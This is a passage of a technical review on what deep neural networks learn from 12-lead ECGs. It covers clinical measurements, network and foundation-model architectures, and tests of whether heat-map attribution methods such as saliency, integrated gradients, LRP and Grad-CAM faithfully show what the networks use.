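# Explaining what deep networks learn from ECG signals and how it relates to clinical concepts

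## What do cardiologists measure on an ECG, and what does a network compute instead?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The recording takes about ten seconds and is inexpensive, and doctors have used it for more than a century to diagnose disturbed rhythms, heart attacks and faults in the heart's electrical conduction. They read it using a fixed set of named waves and intervals, each with a normal range. In recent years, researchers have also trained deep neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with up to hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, on the raw voltages. Some of these networks estimate things that cardiologists do not read from an ECG, including the patient's age, the strength of the heart muscle and the risk of dying within a year. The networks output a number without explaining how they reached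 it, so researchers are trying to find out what they have learned and how much of it matches concepts that cardiologists have already named.

### Waves, intervals and leads

A resting heart muscle cell is electrically negative inside. During a heartbeat, depolarisation, the loss of this negative charge, spreads through the muscle as a wave and makes the cells contract. The cells then repolarise, recovering their charge before the next beat. The ECG shows the sum of these electrical changes over all the cells, and each normal beat produces the same sequence of marks.

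| Part of the trace | Where it lies | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| P wave | Small first bump | Depolarisation of the atria, the upper chambers |
| PR interval | Start of P to start of QRS | Travel time of the impulse from atria to ventricles, normally 120 to 200 ms |
| QRS complex | Tall, sharp deflection | Depolarisation of the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, normally 80 to 100 ms |
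| ST segment | End of QRS to start of T | The pause while the ventricles stay depolarised |
| T wave | Broad, rounded bump | Repolarisation of the ventricles |
| QT interval | Start of QRS to end of T | The full electrical cycle of the ventricles |

An ECG records differences in voltage. During the ST segment, the ventricular cells are all at about the same voltage, so the line is nearly flat. When part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply, current flows between the injured and healthy tissue, which shifts the segment up or down. Doctors look for this shift when they suspect a heart attack.

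A standard ECG records 12 leads from ten electrodes on the limbs and chest. Each lead is the voltage between two electrodes, or between one electrode and an average of several. To a first approximation, the heart's electrical activity behaves like a single arrow that changes length and direction through the beat, and each lead records the arrow's projection onto that lead's axis. A wave that travels at right angles to the axis barely registers in that lead. Because all 12 leads record the same process, much of their information overlaps.

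### How a program makes a measurement

QRS duration and T-wave amplitude are engineered features, meaning quantities that people defined and a program measures. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007) describes how digital machines obtain them. The machine samples the voltage, typically 500 times a second, and filters out noise from breathing, muscle and mains current. It finds each QRS complex and sets aside beats of unusual shape. It then aligns the remaining beats and averages them, lead by lead, into one representative beat. It locates the onset and offset of each wave on that beat before measuring heights and widths. Finally, it applies diagnostic rules, such as calling a PR interval above 200 ms a first-degree heart block.

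Averaging makes small waves measurable but removes differences between beats. The start or end of a wave can be invisible in a single lead, so the program measures durations from the earliest onset to the latest offset found in any lead. This gives a longer duration than most single leads would. Manufacturers do this differently, and Kligfield and colleagues note that the differences between systems can be large enough to change a diagnosis.

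The QT interval shows how much convention a familiar number can contain. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so doctors correct it for RR, the time between beats. Suppose that the program measures a QT of 400 ms in a patient whose beats come 0.8 s apart, or 75 a minute. The most widely used correction, Bazett's, divides by the square root of RR:

QTc = QT / √RR = 400 / √0.8 ≈ 447 ms

Rautaharju, Surawicz and Gettes (2009), in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*, suggest calling the corrected interval prolonged from 450 ms in men and 460 ms in women, so this patient is just within the limit. If the program had placed the end of the T wave 10 ms later, the corrected interval would have been 458 ms, which is prolonged for a man. That is a small difference, because the T wave fades out gradually and QT measurements in different leads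 of one healthy person can differ by 50 ms. The result also depends on the formula. Fridericia's correction uses the cube root and turns the same 400 ms into 431 ms. Bazett derived his formula from 39 young subjects in 1920, and its corrected values still depend on heart rate, which is why Rautaharju and colleagues recommend linear regression instead.

For all that, anyone who doubts a QTc can look at the trace, move the marker and do the sum again.

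### The same trace inside a network

*Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features* (Attia, Lerman and Friedman, 2021) gives the dimensions of two networks from the Mayo Clinic, one that estimates age and one that classifies sex. Both are convolutional networks, the most common kind in this field. Their input is the recording itself, with no beats or waves marked. It has 12 leads of 5,000 voltages each, and the program pads each lead with zeros to 5,120.

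A convolutional layer slides filters along the trace. Each filter is a short row of numbers called weights. At every position, the layer multiplies the voltages by the weights and adds up the products. A filter whose weights run from negative to positive produces a large value on a rising slope. The layer then applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero, and often shortens the result by keeping only the largest value in each short window. The next layer applies its own filters to these outputs, so it responds to arrangements of slopes and peaks over a longer stretch of the trace. The convolutional blocks of the Mayo networks reduce the original 60,000 numbers to 640. A few more layers combine the 640 into an age in years or a probability that the patient is male.

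Those 640 numbers are learned features, quantities that the network computes because they helped in training. Together they form an embedding, the list of numbers that represents one ECG at a given layer of the network. They take the place of engineered features, such as the 245 that the Mayo researchers had for each recording, but they have no names, units or definitions.

Training adjusts the network's weights only to reduce the error in its age estimates. The weights start out random. The training program repeatedly feeds in ECGs from people of known age, compares the network's estimates with the true ages, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If QRS duration helps to estimate age, some trace of it will probably appear in the embedding, perhaps in one number, perhaps spread across a hundred. If a slight asymmetry that nobody has ever measured helps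 more, it will probably appear too. Two sets of features that give equally accurate ages score equally well, even if a cardiologist could read only one of them.

This holds even when the labels come from textbook rules. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, trained a network on more than two million Brazilian recordings to recognise six standard abnormalities, and it did at least as well as junior doctors on all six. Most of its errors were close to the official cut-offs, such as diagnosing a slow heart rate in patients slightly above the limit of 50 beats a minute. The researchers think the network had not encoded the sharp threshold. On this reading, it had learned something that agrees with the rule in nearly all cases.

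### Foundation models

An ECG foundation model is a network trained on a very large number of ECGs, mostly without diagnostic labels, whose embeddings researchers reuse for many tasks. Most current ones are transformers, an architecture best known from language models. A typical example is the encoder in *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a system for answering questions about ECGs. The encoder splits each lead into 99 overlapping patches of 200 ms, one starting every 100 ms, and turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers. The transformer layers then recompute every list as a weighted mixture of the lists for other patches, with weights that depend on their content. A single layer can therefore combine information from beats several seconds apart, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to do so.

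The networks differ more in training than in architecture. *LEAP-LLM* hid 40% of the patches in 805,926 recordings, trained the network to reconstruct the missing voltages by minimising the squared error, and then kept only the encoder. *ECG-LLM* (2026) uses nearly the same method, which works because neighbouring waves and the other leads contain enough information to fill the gap. The main alternative is contrastive training, in which the network learns to pick out the true continuation of a recording from among decoys, or to match two pieces of the same recording.

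Researchers usually either retrain such a model on their own task or freeze it and fit a small classifier to its embeddings, as *FOUND-AF* (2026) does with nine public models to detect atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. Foundation models need not be transformers. ECGFounder, one of the best known, is a convolutional network trained on diagnostic labels for 10.77 million ECGs. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) compared architectures on up to 11 million recordings and found that state space models, which process a signal in order while updating a running memory, outperformed transformers and convolutional networks.

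None of these objectives requires nameable features either. Representing heart rate and wave shape helps a network reconstruct missing voltages. The hum of a particular recorder may help too, in which case the same 512 numbers would also encode it.

### Tasks that no reader can do by eye

When a network detects a slow heart rate, a doctor can check the trace, so there is little need for an explanation. Demand for explanations grew with tasks that doctors cannot check by eye. Studies of these tasks commonly report their results using three measures.

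The field began with detecting a weak heart muscle. Doctors usually assess this by left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of blood that the main pumping chamber ejects per beat, which normally takes an ultrasound scan to determine. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes a 2019 network that detected an LVEF of 35% or less from the ECG alone with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC (or AUC) measures only how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the chosen threshold, the network identified 86.3% of patients with a low LVEF and correctly cleared 85.7% of the others. If 2% of a population had a low LVEF, only about one in nine people the network flagged would have it.

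For a quantity such as age, the usual measures are correlation and R². The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two quantities follow a straight line. R² is the share of the variance in one quantity that a model of it explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − mean)²

Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, tested an age network on 218,169 Brazilian patients. It was off by 8.4 years on average, with an *r* of 0.84 and an R² of 0.71. In a second group, of public servants, the average error was almost the same, but R² fell to 0.32. The public servants were closer to one another in age, so the same error was larger relative to the variation in age. The 0.32 is *r* squared, which ignores any constant bias. Applying the formula above to the published errors gives an R² below zero,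 which means that guessing the group's mean age for everyone would have done better. An R² therefore means little unless we know how spread out the data are and how the researchers calculated R².

Patients whose age the network overestimated by more than eight years died at 1.79 times the rate of those with a well-matched estimate, after adjustment for age and sex. Among people with normal ECGs the ratio was still 1.53, although the standard measurements hardly differed between the groups. Median QRS duration, for example, was 92 ms in those whose age was overestimated and 90 ms in the rest. Networks predict sex more easily than age. The network in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* identified sex with an AUROC of 0.947.

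*Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues, 2019) tested whether cardiologists can see what a network uses to predict death within a year. Three cardiologists looked at 401 age- and sex-matched pairs of ECGs that physicians had read as normal. In each pair, one patient had died within the year and the other had not, and the network had been right about both. The cardiologists picked the patient who died in 55 to 68% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. After studying 240 other pairs with the outcomes marked, they tried again and scored 50 to 75%. At least one of them may have learned to see something, but the pattern stayed mostly invisible to them.

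The pattern may still lie within the standard measurements. Raghunath and colleagues also trained a conventional model on 39 items from the clinical report, nine numbers and 30 diagnostic labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.772 against the network's 0.822 on the same recordings. The gap is real, but the 39 items leave out much of the ECG, including the wave heights in individual leads. A fuller set of engineered features might close part of the gap.

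### Three meanings of "explain"

People who want such a network explained may be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to another.

Cardiologists may want to know which leads and which part of the beat a prediction depended on. Suppose a network predicts a low LVEF based on the QRS complex in the chest leads. Knowing this narrows down the possible explanations, but it doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the complex being wide, notched, small or oddly timed.

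Or they may want the pattern itself, stated so that someone else could look for it. Attia and colleagues define a reasonable explanation in this sense, as a translation of the model's rules into terms that a human expert can understand and apply. Examples would include the statement "The QRS complex is wider than usual and notched in the lateral leads" or a formula over engineered features that reproduced the network's output.

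The remaining question is whether the pattern reflects real physiology. A wide QRS complex could be associated with a weak heart because the impulse spreads slowly through scarred muscle. A faint ripple on the baseline could be associated with it just as reliably because the hospital recorded its sickest patients on one particular machine. Sau and Ng (2023), in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, describe chest X-ray models that were meant to detect covid-19 but relied on the marker showing that a portable scanner took the image. Portable scanners tend to be used for sicker patients. The marker's location was known and the pattern was clear, but it had nothing to do with the lungs. Inspecting the network alone cannot settle whether a pattern is physiological, because the answer depends on how the pattern got into the data.

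## Which parts of the trace drive a prediction, and can heat maps be trusted to show them?

Cardiologists who want to know which parts of an ECG led to a prediction usually get a heat map, a copy of the trace with the important stretches marked in colour. The colours represent an attribution, which is a score for how much each point or lead contributed to that prediction. At least a dozen methods compute such scores, most of them borrowed from image recognition, and they often produce different maps for the same network and ECG. A map is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computed. Some maps are merely plausible, meaning that they mark the parts of the beat a cardiologist would have looked at anyway.

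### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest method calculates the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes as one voltage increases. Software can calculate this for all 60,000 voltages of a ten-second ECG at once, using the same procedure that adjusts the weights in training. A saliency map shows the absolute size of each gradient. These maps look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the ECG, each with different random noise added. Another variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the voltage at that point.

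A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change, which can differ greatly from how much an input contributed. Suppose a network has a single input x and computes

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map would give x no importance, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. An ECG network may behave similarly when it assigns a diagnosis a probability near 1. If a QRS complex is 180 ms wide and the probability would be just as high at 170 ms, the gradients along the complex could be close to zero.

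Integrated gradients avoids this by comparing the ECG with a reference input, called the baseline. It moves from the baseline b to the actual input x in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here i is one point of the trace and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Its average is ½, so integrated gradients assigns the input 2 × ½ = 1, the whole output. In general, the scores of all the points add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the network's output for the ECG and its output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, guarantees that the total is right, but not that the method has divided it sensibly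 among the points.

The usual baseline for an ECG is a flat line at zero. Wherever the recorded voltage is also zero, the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) is zero, so the point gets no score, however the network uses it. But flat stretches can be informative. In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting, so the P wave is missing, and a method that compares the trace with a flat line has difficulty scoring that absence. Some methods use a blurred copy of the trace as the baseline, or average over several baselines, but each choice changes what the scores mean.

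### Passing relevance backwards, and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its activation:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the score of unit j, xᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer before, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The formula omits a constant term. If a unit with a score of 1 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two earlier units, those units get 0.75 and 0.25 of its score. The total score stays roughly the same from layer to layer, down to the input voltages. But when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the scores become enormous. Several rules deal with this. The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, the αβ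 rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, and a third rule ignores the activations and uses only the squared weights. These rules can give quite different maps.

Grad-CAM, probably the most popular method for ECGs, stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the voltages. As *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* describes, the software calculates the gradient of the chosen diagnosis with respect to the output of every filter in that layer. It averages these gradients over each filter to get one weight per filter, multiplies each filter's output by its weight, and adds up the results. It then stretches the sum to the length of the input and lays it over the trace.

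The stretching makes the map coarse. If the earlier layers shorten a trace sampled 500 times a second by a factor of 64, each value in the last layer covers 128 ms. That is longer than a normal QRS complex, so the map could not separate the start of the complex from its end. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* extends Grad-CAM to a transformer foundation model by applying it to the last attention layer and turning the patch embeddings back into a time series, but the main tests described below all used convolutional networks.

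### Removing parts of the trace

In occlusion, the researcher blanks out part of the ECG, reruns the network and records how much the output changes. This requires no access to the network's internal workings.

LIME and SHAP extend this idea to combinations of segments. LIME divides the ECG into segments, makes many copies with random segments altered, and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for these copies. Each segment's coefficient is its score. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average amount a segment adds to the network's output when it is put back, taken over every possible order of putting the segments back. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.1 with both the QRS complex and the T wave blanked, 0.5 with only the QRS complex present, 0.3 with only the T wave, and 0.9 with both. The QRS complex adds 0.4 if it is put back first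 and 0.6 if it is put back second, so its score is 0.5. The T wave scores 0.3 by the same calculation. The two scores add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Twelve segments have 4,096 combinations, so programs usually test only a sample of them.

*Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on 8,939 Danish ECGs to measure intervals and wave heights, tested them on 6,667 others, and then blanked one wave at a time, a method called occlusion. The network for T-wave height was normally off by about 6 µV. With the T wave blanked, its error rose to 339 µV, while predicting the average height for everyone would have given an error of only 129 µV. T waves in this group were typically about 327 µV high in one chest lead, so the network had probably treated the blank as a T wave with almost no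 height. Blanking a wave gives the network a different ECG, often one that no patient would produce, rather than simply hiding information.

Blanking can also miss important waves, because if two waves carry the same information, removing either one alone may change very little and both will look unimportant. Hicks and colleagues gave this network a single averaged beat, which contains no interval between beats, and it still estimated heart rate to within 1.6 beats a minute. The error rose to 2.9 when they blanked the P wave, 3.6 for the QRS complex and 4.8 for the T wave. Always guessing the average heart rate would have given an error of 8.6, so the information was evidently spread over the whole beat.

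### What the maps showed between 2021 and 2024

The best-known attribution results on ECGs come from convolutional networks of this period. Most of them indicate that the networks relied on the same parts of the trace that cardiologists examine.

*Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) examined the Brazilian network that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained to recognise six abnormalities. It used 200 recordings with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 normal ones from a Chinese database. In left bundle branch block, the impulse reaches the left ventricle late, which widens the QRS complex and usually turns the T wave in the opposite direction to it. Bender and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a flat baseline and 64 steps. They then averaged the scores by lead and over an average beat, which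 improved on the common practice of showing a few well-chosen examples.

For both atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block, the scores differed most from those of normal recordings in V1, a chest lead in which cardiologists look for signs of both. The QRS complex had the highest scores. In normal recordings, the P wave had strongly negative scores for atrial fibrillation, and a T wave pointing in its normal direction had strongly negative scores for left bundle branch block. The network seemed to use these waves as evidence against the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues concluded that it had learned textbook knowledge, though they found little sign that it used the textbook criteria for left bundle branch block in the leads on the left side of the chest.

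They obtained similar results on PTB-XL, a public German collection of 21,799 ECGs. Bender (2023), in *Toward Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Models for 12-Lead ECGs*, repeated the analysis on roughly 150,000 recordings from Göttingen and also found much the same pattern. The maps are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one database, but they could still be unfaithful to the model, because a biased method would produce the same bias on every database. The high scores on the QRS complex are weaker evidence, because integrated gradients with a flat baseline multiplies gradients by voltage, and the QRS complex is the tallest part of the beat. The negative scores on the P wave are more convincing, because P waves are small and a bias toward tall waves would not have singled them out.

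Less reassuringly, the high scores tended to gather on noise or signal drift when a recording contained either. In one missed case of atrial fibrillation they clustered around a disturbance in lead V1, which may well explain the miss, but in another recording the network gave the correct diagnosis even though the scores were on the disturbance. The maps also differed when Bender and colleagues compared integrated gradients with four versions of LRP. The ε and αβ rules put high scores around the R peak, the tallest point of the QRS complex, while the squared-weight rule gave higher scores to artefacts and the waves between these peaks. The researchers preferred integrated gradients because its results were the most distinct, but that doesn't test whether the maps are faithful to what the network used.

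Hicks and colleagues used ECGradCAM, a version of Grad-CAM that produces a map for each lead and averages them. When a network measured QRS duration, the map highlighted the QRS complex. When it measured the QT interval, the map highlighted the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave. For the PR interval, the map also highlighted the T wave, which is not part of that interval's definition. Hicks and colleagues suggest that the network needs to process the whole beat before it can focus on the relevant part. But their blanking experiment suggests that the T wave mattered little, since blanking it raised the average PR error only from 2.7 to 3.8 ms, compared with 33 ms when they blanked the P wave.

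They also trained a network to tell men from women, and it was correct for 89% of the ECGs. The maps highlighted the QRS complex, particularly the downslope of the R wave. Here the blanking experiment supported the maps, because accuracy fell most without the QRS complex, to 62%, compared with 80% without the T wave and 87.5% without the P wave.

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, trained two networks of different depth on PTB-XL and averaged saliency maps over the 100 recordings with the highest score for each diagnosis. For an enlarged left ventricle, both networks gave most weight to the R peaks in leads V5, V1 and V6. This partly matches a common rule for the diagnosis, which adds the height of the R wave in V5 to the depth of the S wave in V1, but the maps showed little sign of the S wave. For old infarctions, the maps marked nearly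 the same places where cardiologists look for damage: the start of the QRS complex in V1 and V2 for infarctions at the front of the heart, and the Q wave, the first downward part of the complex, in leads II, III, aVF and aVL for those on its underside.

The agreement was close for both networks. But the diagnostic labels came largely from people applying these rules, so a network that reproduced the labels well could be expected to rely on similar parts of the trace. A convincing map for a known diagnosis is weak evidence that the same method would be right about an unknown pattern.

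### Tests with a known answer

Wagner and colleagues also devised a test in which the right answer was known in advance. They trained networks to predict the height of the P wave, R wave or T wave in each lead, then checked whether, for example, the map for P-wave height in V1 marked the P wave in V1. They compared saliency, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP in six experiments, one for each combination of three waves and two networks.

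Only saliency gave the highest score to the correct part of the beat in all six. Integrated gradients and LRP put most of their scores on the R peak even when the network was measuring a different wave, and Grad-CAM had a similar problem. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may have used the R peak as a landmark for finding the smaller waves, which would justify some weight there. But this doesn't readily explain why the R peak should count for more than the wave whose height the network had to estimate.

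Marking the correct lead was harder. All the methods did worse in the limb leads than in the chest leads. LRP and integrated gradients did best in the chest leads, while saliency did best in the limb leads. Four of the six limb leads can be calculated from the other two. A network can therefore measure a wave in one limb lead from the others, so there may be no single lead that the map should mark.

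### Randomised weights, deleted points and repeated training

*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of heat maps on ECGs so far. The team used 873,710 averaged beats from Utrecht and trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, starting each network from different random weights. The networks' average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The team applied 12 attribution methods to the 90 networks, producing more than 1.5 million maps.

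One experiment replaced the trained weights of a network for atrial fibrillation with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should not resemble the original ones. If they do, the maps partly reflect the ECG itself or the network's architecture. For most methods, the correlation with the original maps fell to nearly zero. It fell more slowly and never reached zero for saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back).

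In another experiment, they replaced the points that each map scored highest, 1% at a time up to 30%, with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus some noise. If a map is faithful, the network's performance should drop quickly. The average AUROC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and to about 0.65 for saliency, gradient × input and DeepLiftSHAP, a method that compares activations with those for reference ECGs. Most of the others ended near 0.75. With Grad-CAM the AUROC was still 0.92, so the network needed almost none of the points that Grad-CAM had marked as important.

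SmoothGrad and saliency therefore did well on deletion and badly on randomisation. The deletion test may favour them somewhat, because a gradient marks the points where a small change most affects the output, and the test makes its changes, including the noise, at those points. More generally, an ECG with 30% of its points replaced is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

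The methods also disagreed with one another. Correlations between families of methods were uniformly low, and correlations among the methods that compare the ECG with a baseline ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. Some disagreement is expected, because some methods measure a gradient and others a share of the output, but a clinician looking at a red patch cannot tell which one it represents.

Agreement between training runs was not much better. For most methods, maps from networks that differed only in their random starting weights had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad reached 0.82 and guided Grad-CAM only 0.29. The methods may still be faithful, because two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different parts of the trace and should then produce different maps. Either way, the disagreement is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover a new sign of disease from a map,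 because the next training run might highlight a different part of the trace.

### Grad-CAM's record

Grad-CAM performed poorly in both of these studies, and even worse in a smaller one. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) trained image networks on pictures of single heartbeats to detect a dangerously long QT interval. One network received ordinary black traces, and the other received traces with the area under the QT interval coloured by risk. They tested eight attribution methods by disturbing the regions each map marked and measuring how far the predicted risk fell. Grad-CAM's median score was 0.003, whereas several other methods exceeded 0.6 with the coloured traces.

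In the same study, Grad-CAM's maps hardly changed when Hutchinson and colleagues altered the input slightly (a stability of 0.999 out of 1), but they carried almost no information about what the network relied on. Guided backpropagation was also very stable and was among the best methods overall. However, Arends and colleagues found that its maps partly persist when the network's weights are randomised, so its stability may be weak evidence in its favour. LRP's stability was only about 0.01, so even a slight change to the input produced an entirely different map.

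These figures come from at-risk beats of only 17 people at a first visit and 7 at a second, and they depend heavily on whether the network was right. For guided backpropagation, the median faithfulness was 0.70 on beats the network correctly flagged and −0.09 on those it missed, partly because a predicted risk that is already near zero cannot fall much. When Hutchinson and colleagues looked only at the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the apparent advantage of the coloured traces in faithfulness disappeared. A difference in such scores between two networks may therefore reflect a difference in their accuracy.

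Krasteva, Stoyanov and colleagues (2025) found in *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in Holter ECG Recordings by ECHOView Images* that their Grad-CAM maps agreed with what cardiologists look at. They also cite a study of networks first trained on photographs in which Grad-CAM marked regions of the ECG that were irrelevant to the decision, but note that other studies of such networks did not report this. They judged their own maps from case studies, and a map can look right in a few cases without showing what the network used. Deletion tests and tests with known answers are more informative, and their results are mostly against Grad-CAM.

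### Tall waves and flat segments

The preference for the R peak is a general weakness. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on PTB-XL, one each for atrioventricular block, ischaemia (a poor blood supply to the heart muscle), right bundle branch block and left bundle branch block. With two cardiologists, they marked the part of the beat that guidelines specify for each condition: the PR interval for atrioventricular block, the ST segment for ischaemia and the QRS complex for the bundle branch blocks. They then calculated the share of each method's positive scores that fell within the marked part, pooled over all correctly detected cases.

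For ischaemia, LRP with the ε rule put 4.6% of its scores on the ST segment. Scattering the scores at random would have put 38.1% there. To compare conditions, Gumpfer and colleagues rescaled these shares so that chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%:

(share − chance share) / (100 − chance share) × 100 = (4.6 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1) × 100 ≈ −54%

The same method scored 96% for right bundle branch block and 91% for left bundle branch block, where the relevant part of the beat is also the tallest. Testing it only on bundle branch blocks would have made it look excellent. Of the 13 methods, nine scored below chance for at least one condition, usually ischaemia.

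Gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP all multiply by the voltage, or by its distance from a baseline, so a tall wave gets a high score even where the network is only slightly sensitive to it. The correlation between the size of the score and the size of the voltage averaged 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.67 for LRP with the ε rule and 0.57 for gradient × input. Gradient × input still stayed above chance for all four conditions, and Gumpfer and colleagues think this is because it subtracts no baseline. This remains a guess, because they compared different methods rather than different baselines within one method.

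Ignoring the size of the voltage made a large difference. The SIGN variants multiply only by the voltage's sign, +1 or −1. With this change, 63.8% of LRP's scores fell on the ST segment, and all three SIGN variants stayed above chance for every condition. Gumpfer and colleagues had proposed SIGN themselves in earlier work, though they have published the code for the comparison.

This test measures only plausibility, because a network might detect ischaemia from the T wave, and a faithful map would then ignore the ST segment. Gumpfer and colleagues say this clearly and base their argument on the contrast between methods. For the same network and recordings, one method puts 4.6% of its scores on the ST segment and another puts 63.8% there, so they can't both accurately describe what the network uses. The comparison alone doesn't show which method is better.

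*IECG* (2026) compares heat maps with abnormalities that experts had marked on individual recordings. ECG-XPLAIM, an existing explanation method, separated the marked from the unmarked parts with an AUROC of 0.526, barely better than chance. *IECG* proposes a rival model, so this is not an independent test, and the network may also have used informative parts of the trace that the experts did not mark. By contrast, *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) cites a comparison in which SHAP and LIME agreed strongly with the features that cardiologists use for conduction abnormalities. However, some of those features involve the tall QRS complex, where many methods appear to perform well.

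The table sets the results of Arends and colleagues next to those of Gumpfer and colleagues for five common methods.

| Method | Do the maps lose all resemblance when weights are random? | AUROC after deleting the top 30% of points (lower is better) | Agreement with guidelines in the worst condition (0% is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | No | 0.65 | −8.6% |
| SmoothGrad | No | 0.50 | −2.9% |
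| Gradient × input | Nearly | 0.65 | 15.5% |
| Integrated gradients | Nearly | About 0.75 | −14.6% |
| Grad-CAM | Nearly | 0.92 | Not tested |

No method does well on every test. Gradient × input has the most consistent record here, which is surprising for such a crude method, but much of its map is just the shape of the ECG. Only saliency passed the wave-height test, but its map still resembles the ECG after the network has lost everything it learned. For a new task, the safest course is probably to try several methods, run these tests on the network being explained, and blank out the highlighted part of the trace to see whether the prediction changes.

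### A location without a property

If a heat map passes every test and marks the T wave, it still doesn't show whether the network used the length of the QT interval, the height of the T wave or its shape, as Arends and colleagues point out. They propose a scale of explanations from 0, a prediction alone, to 5, an explanation like an expert's. Heat maps are at level 1 because they show where the network found something, but not what it found.

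Even accurate heat maps can be hard to interpret, because they give one number to each point of the trace, whereas most of what cardiologists measure is a relation between points. If the PR interval is too long, for example, no single point in it is abnormal. The defining feature of left bundle branch block is a QRS complex at least 120 ms wide, but Wagner and colleagues could not tell from the maps whether width mattered. A separate test based on named concepts showed that both networks used it. Bender and colleagues could not tell whether R peaks had high scores in atrial fibrillation because of their shape or because of the irregular intervals between them, which are one of the two main criteria for the diagnosis.

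Heat maps also don't show when findings matter in combination. In the SHAP example above, the QRS complex alone raised the probability by 0.4 and the T wave alone by 0.2, but together they raised it by 0.8. The extra 0.2 came from the combination, but SHAP split it evenly between the two. ECG diagnosis often depends on such combinations. For example, a raised ST segment in leads V2 and V3 can be harmless by itself but suggests ischaemia when opposite changes appear in other leads (Arends et al.).

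This limit is easy to overlook when the reader already knows what the network measures. The QT map of Hicks and colleagues looks like an excellent explanation because it marks the two ends of an interval whose length the reader knows the network was measuring. Nobody knew what the network for predicting sex was measuring. Its map highlighted the downslope of the R wave, so Hicks and colleagues took the measurements that seemed most relevant, which were QRS duration and the heights and timing of the R and S waves. A simple statistical model using all of these identified sex correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 69% for QRS duration alone and 89% for the network. The remaining 16 points may have come from the exact shape of the slope, or partly from the T wave, whose removal had lowered the network's accuracy by nine points.

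## How much of a network's output can standard ECG measurements account for?

Hicks and colleagues matched part of their sex-classification network's accuracy with a few QRS measurements chosen using a heat map. A more thorough approach is to test how closely all the ECG machine's measurements reproduce the network's output. Attia and colleagues did this in 2021 for the two Mayo Clinic networks that estimate age and classify sex. Their study is probably still the most complete attempt to measure the overlap between engineered and learned features.

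### The Mayo data

In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019) built one network to estimate age and another to estimate sex, using ECGs from 499,727 patients. On 275,056 other patients, the age network was off by 6.9 years on average, with an R² of 0.7, and the sex network had an AUROC of 0.97.

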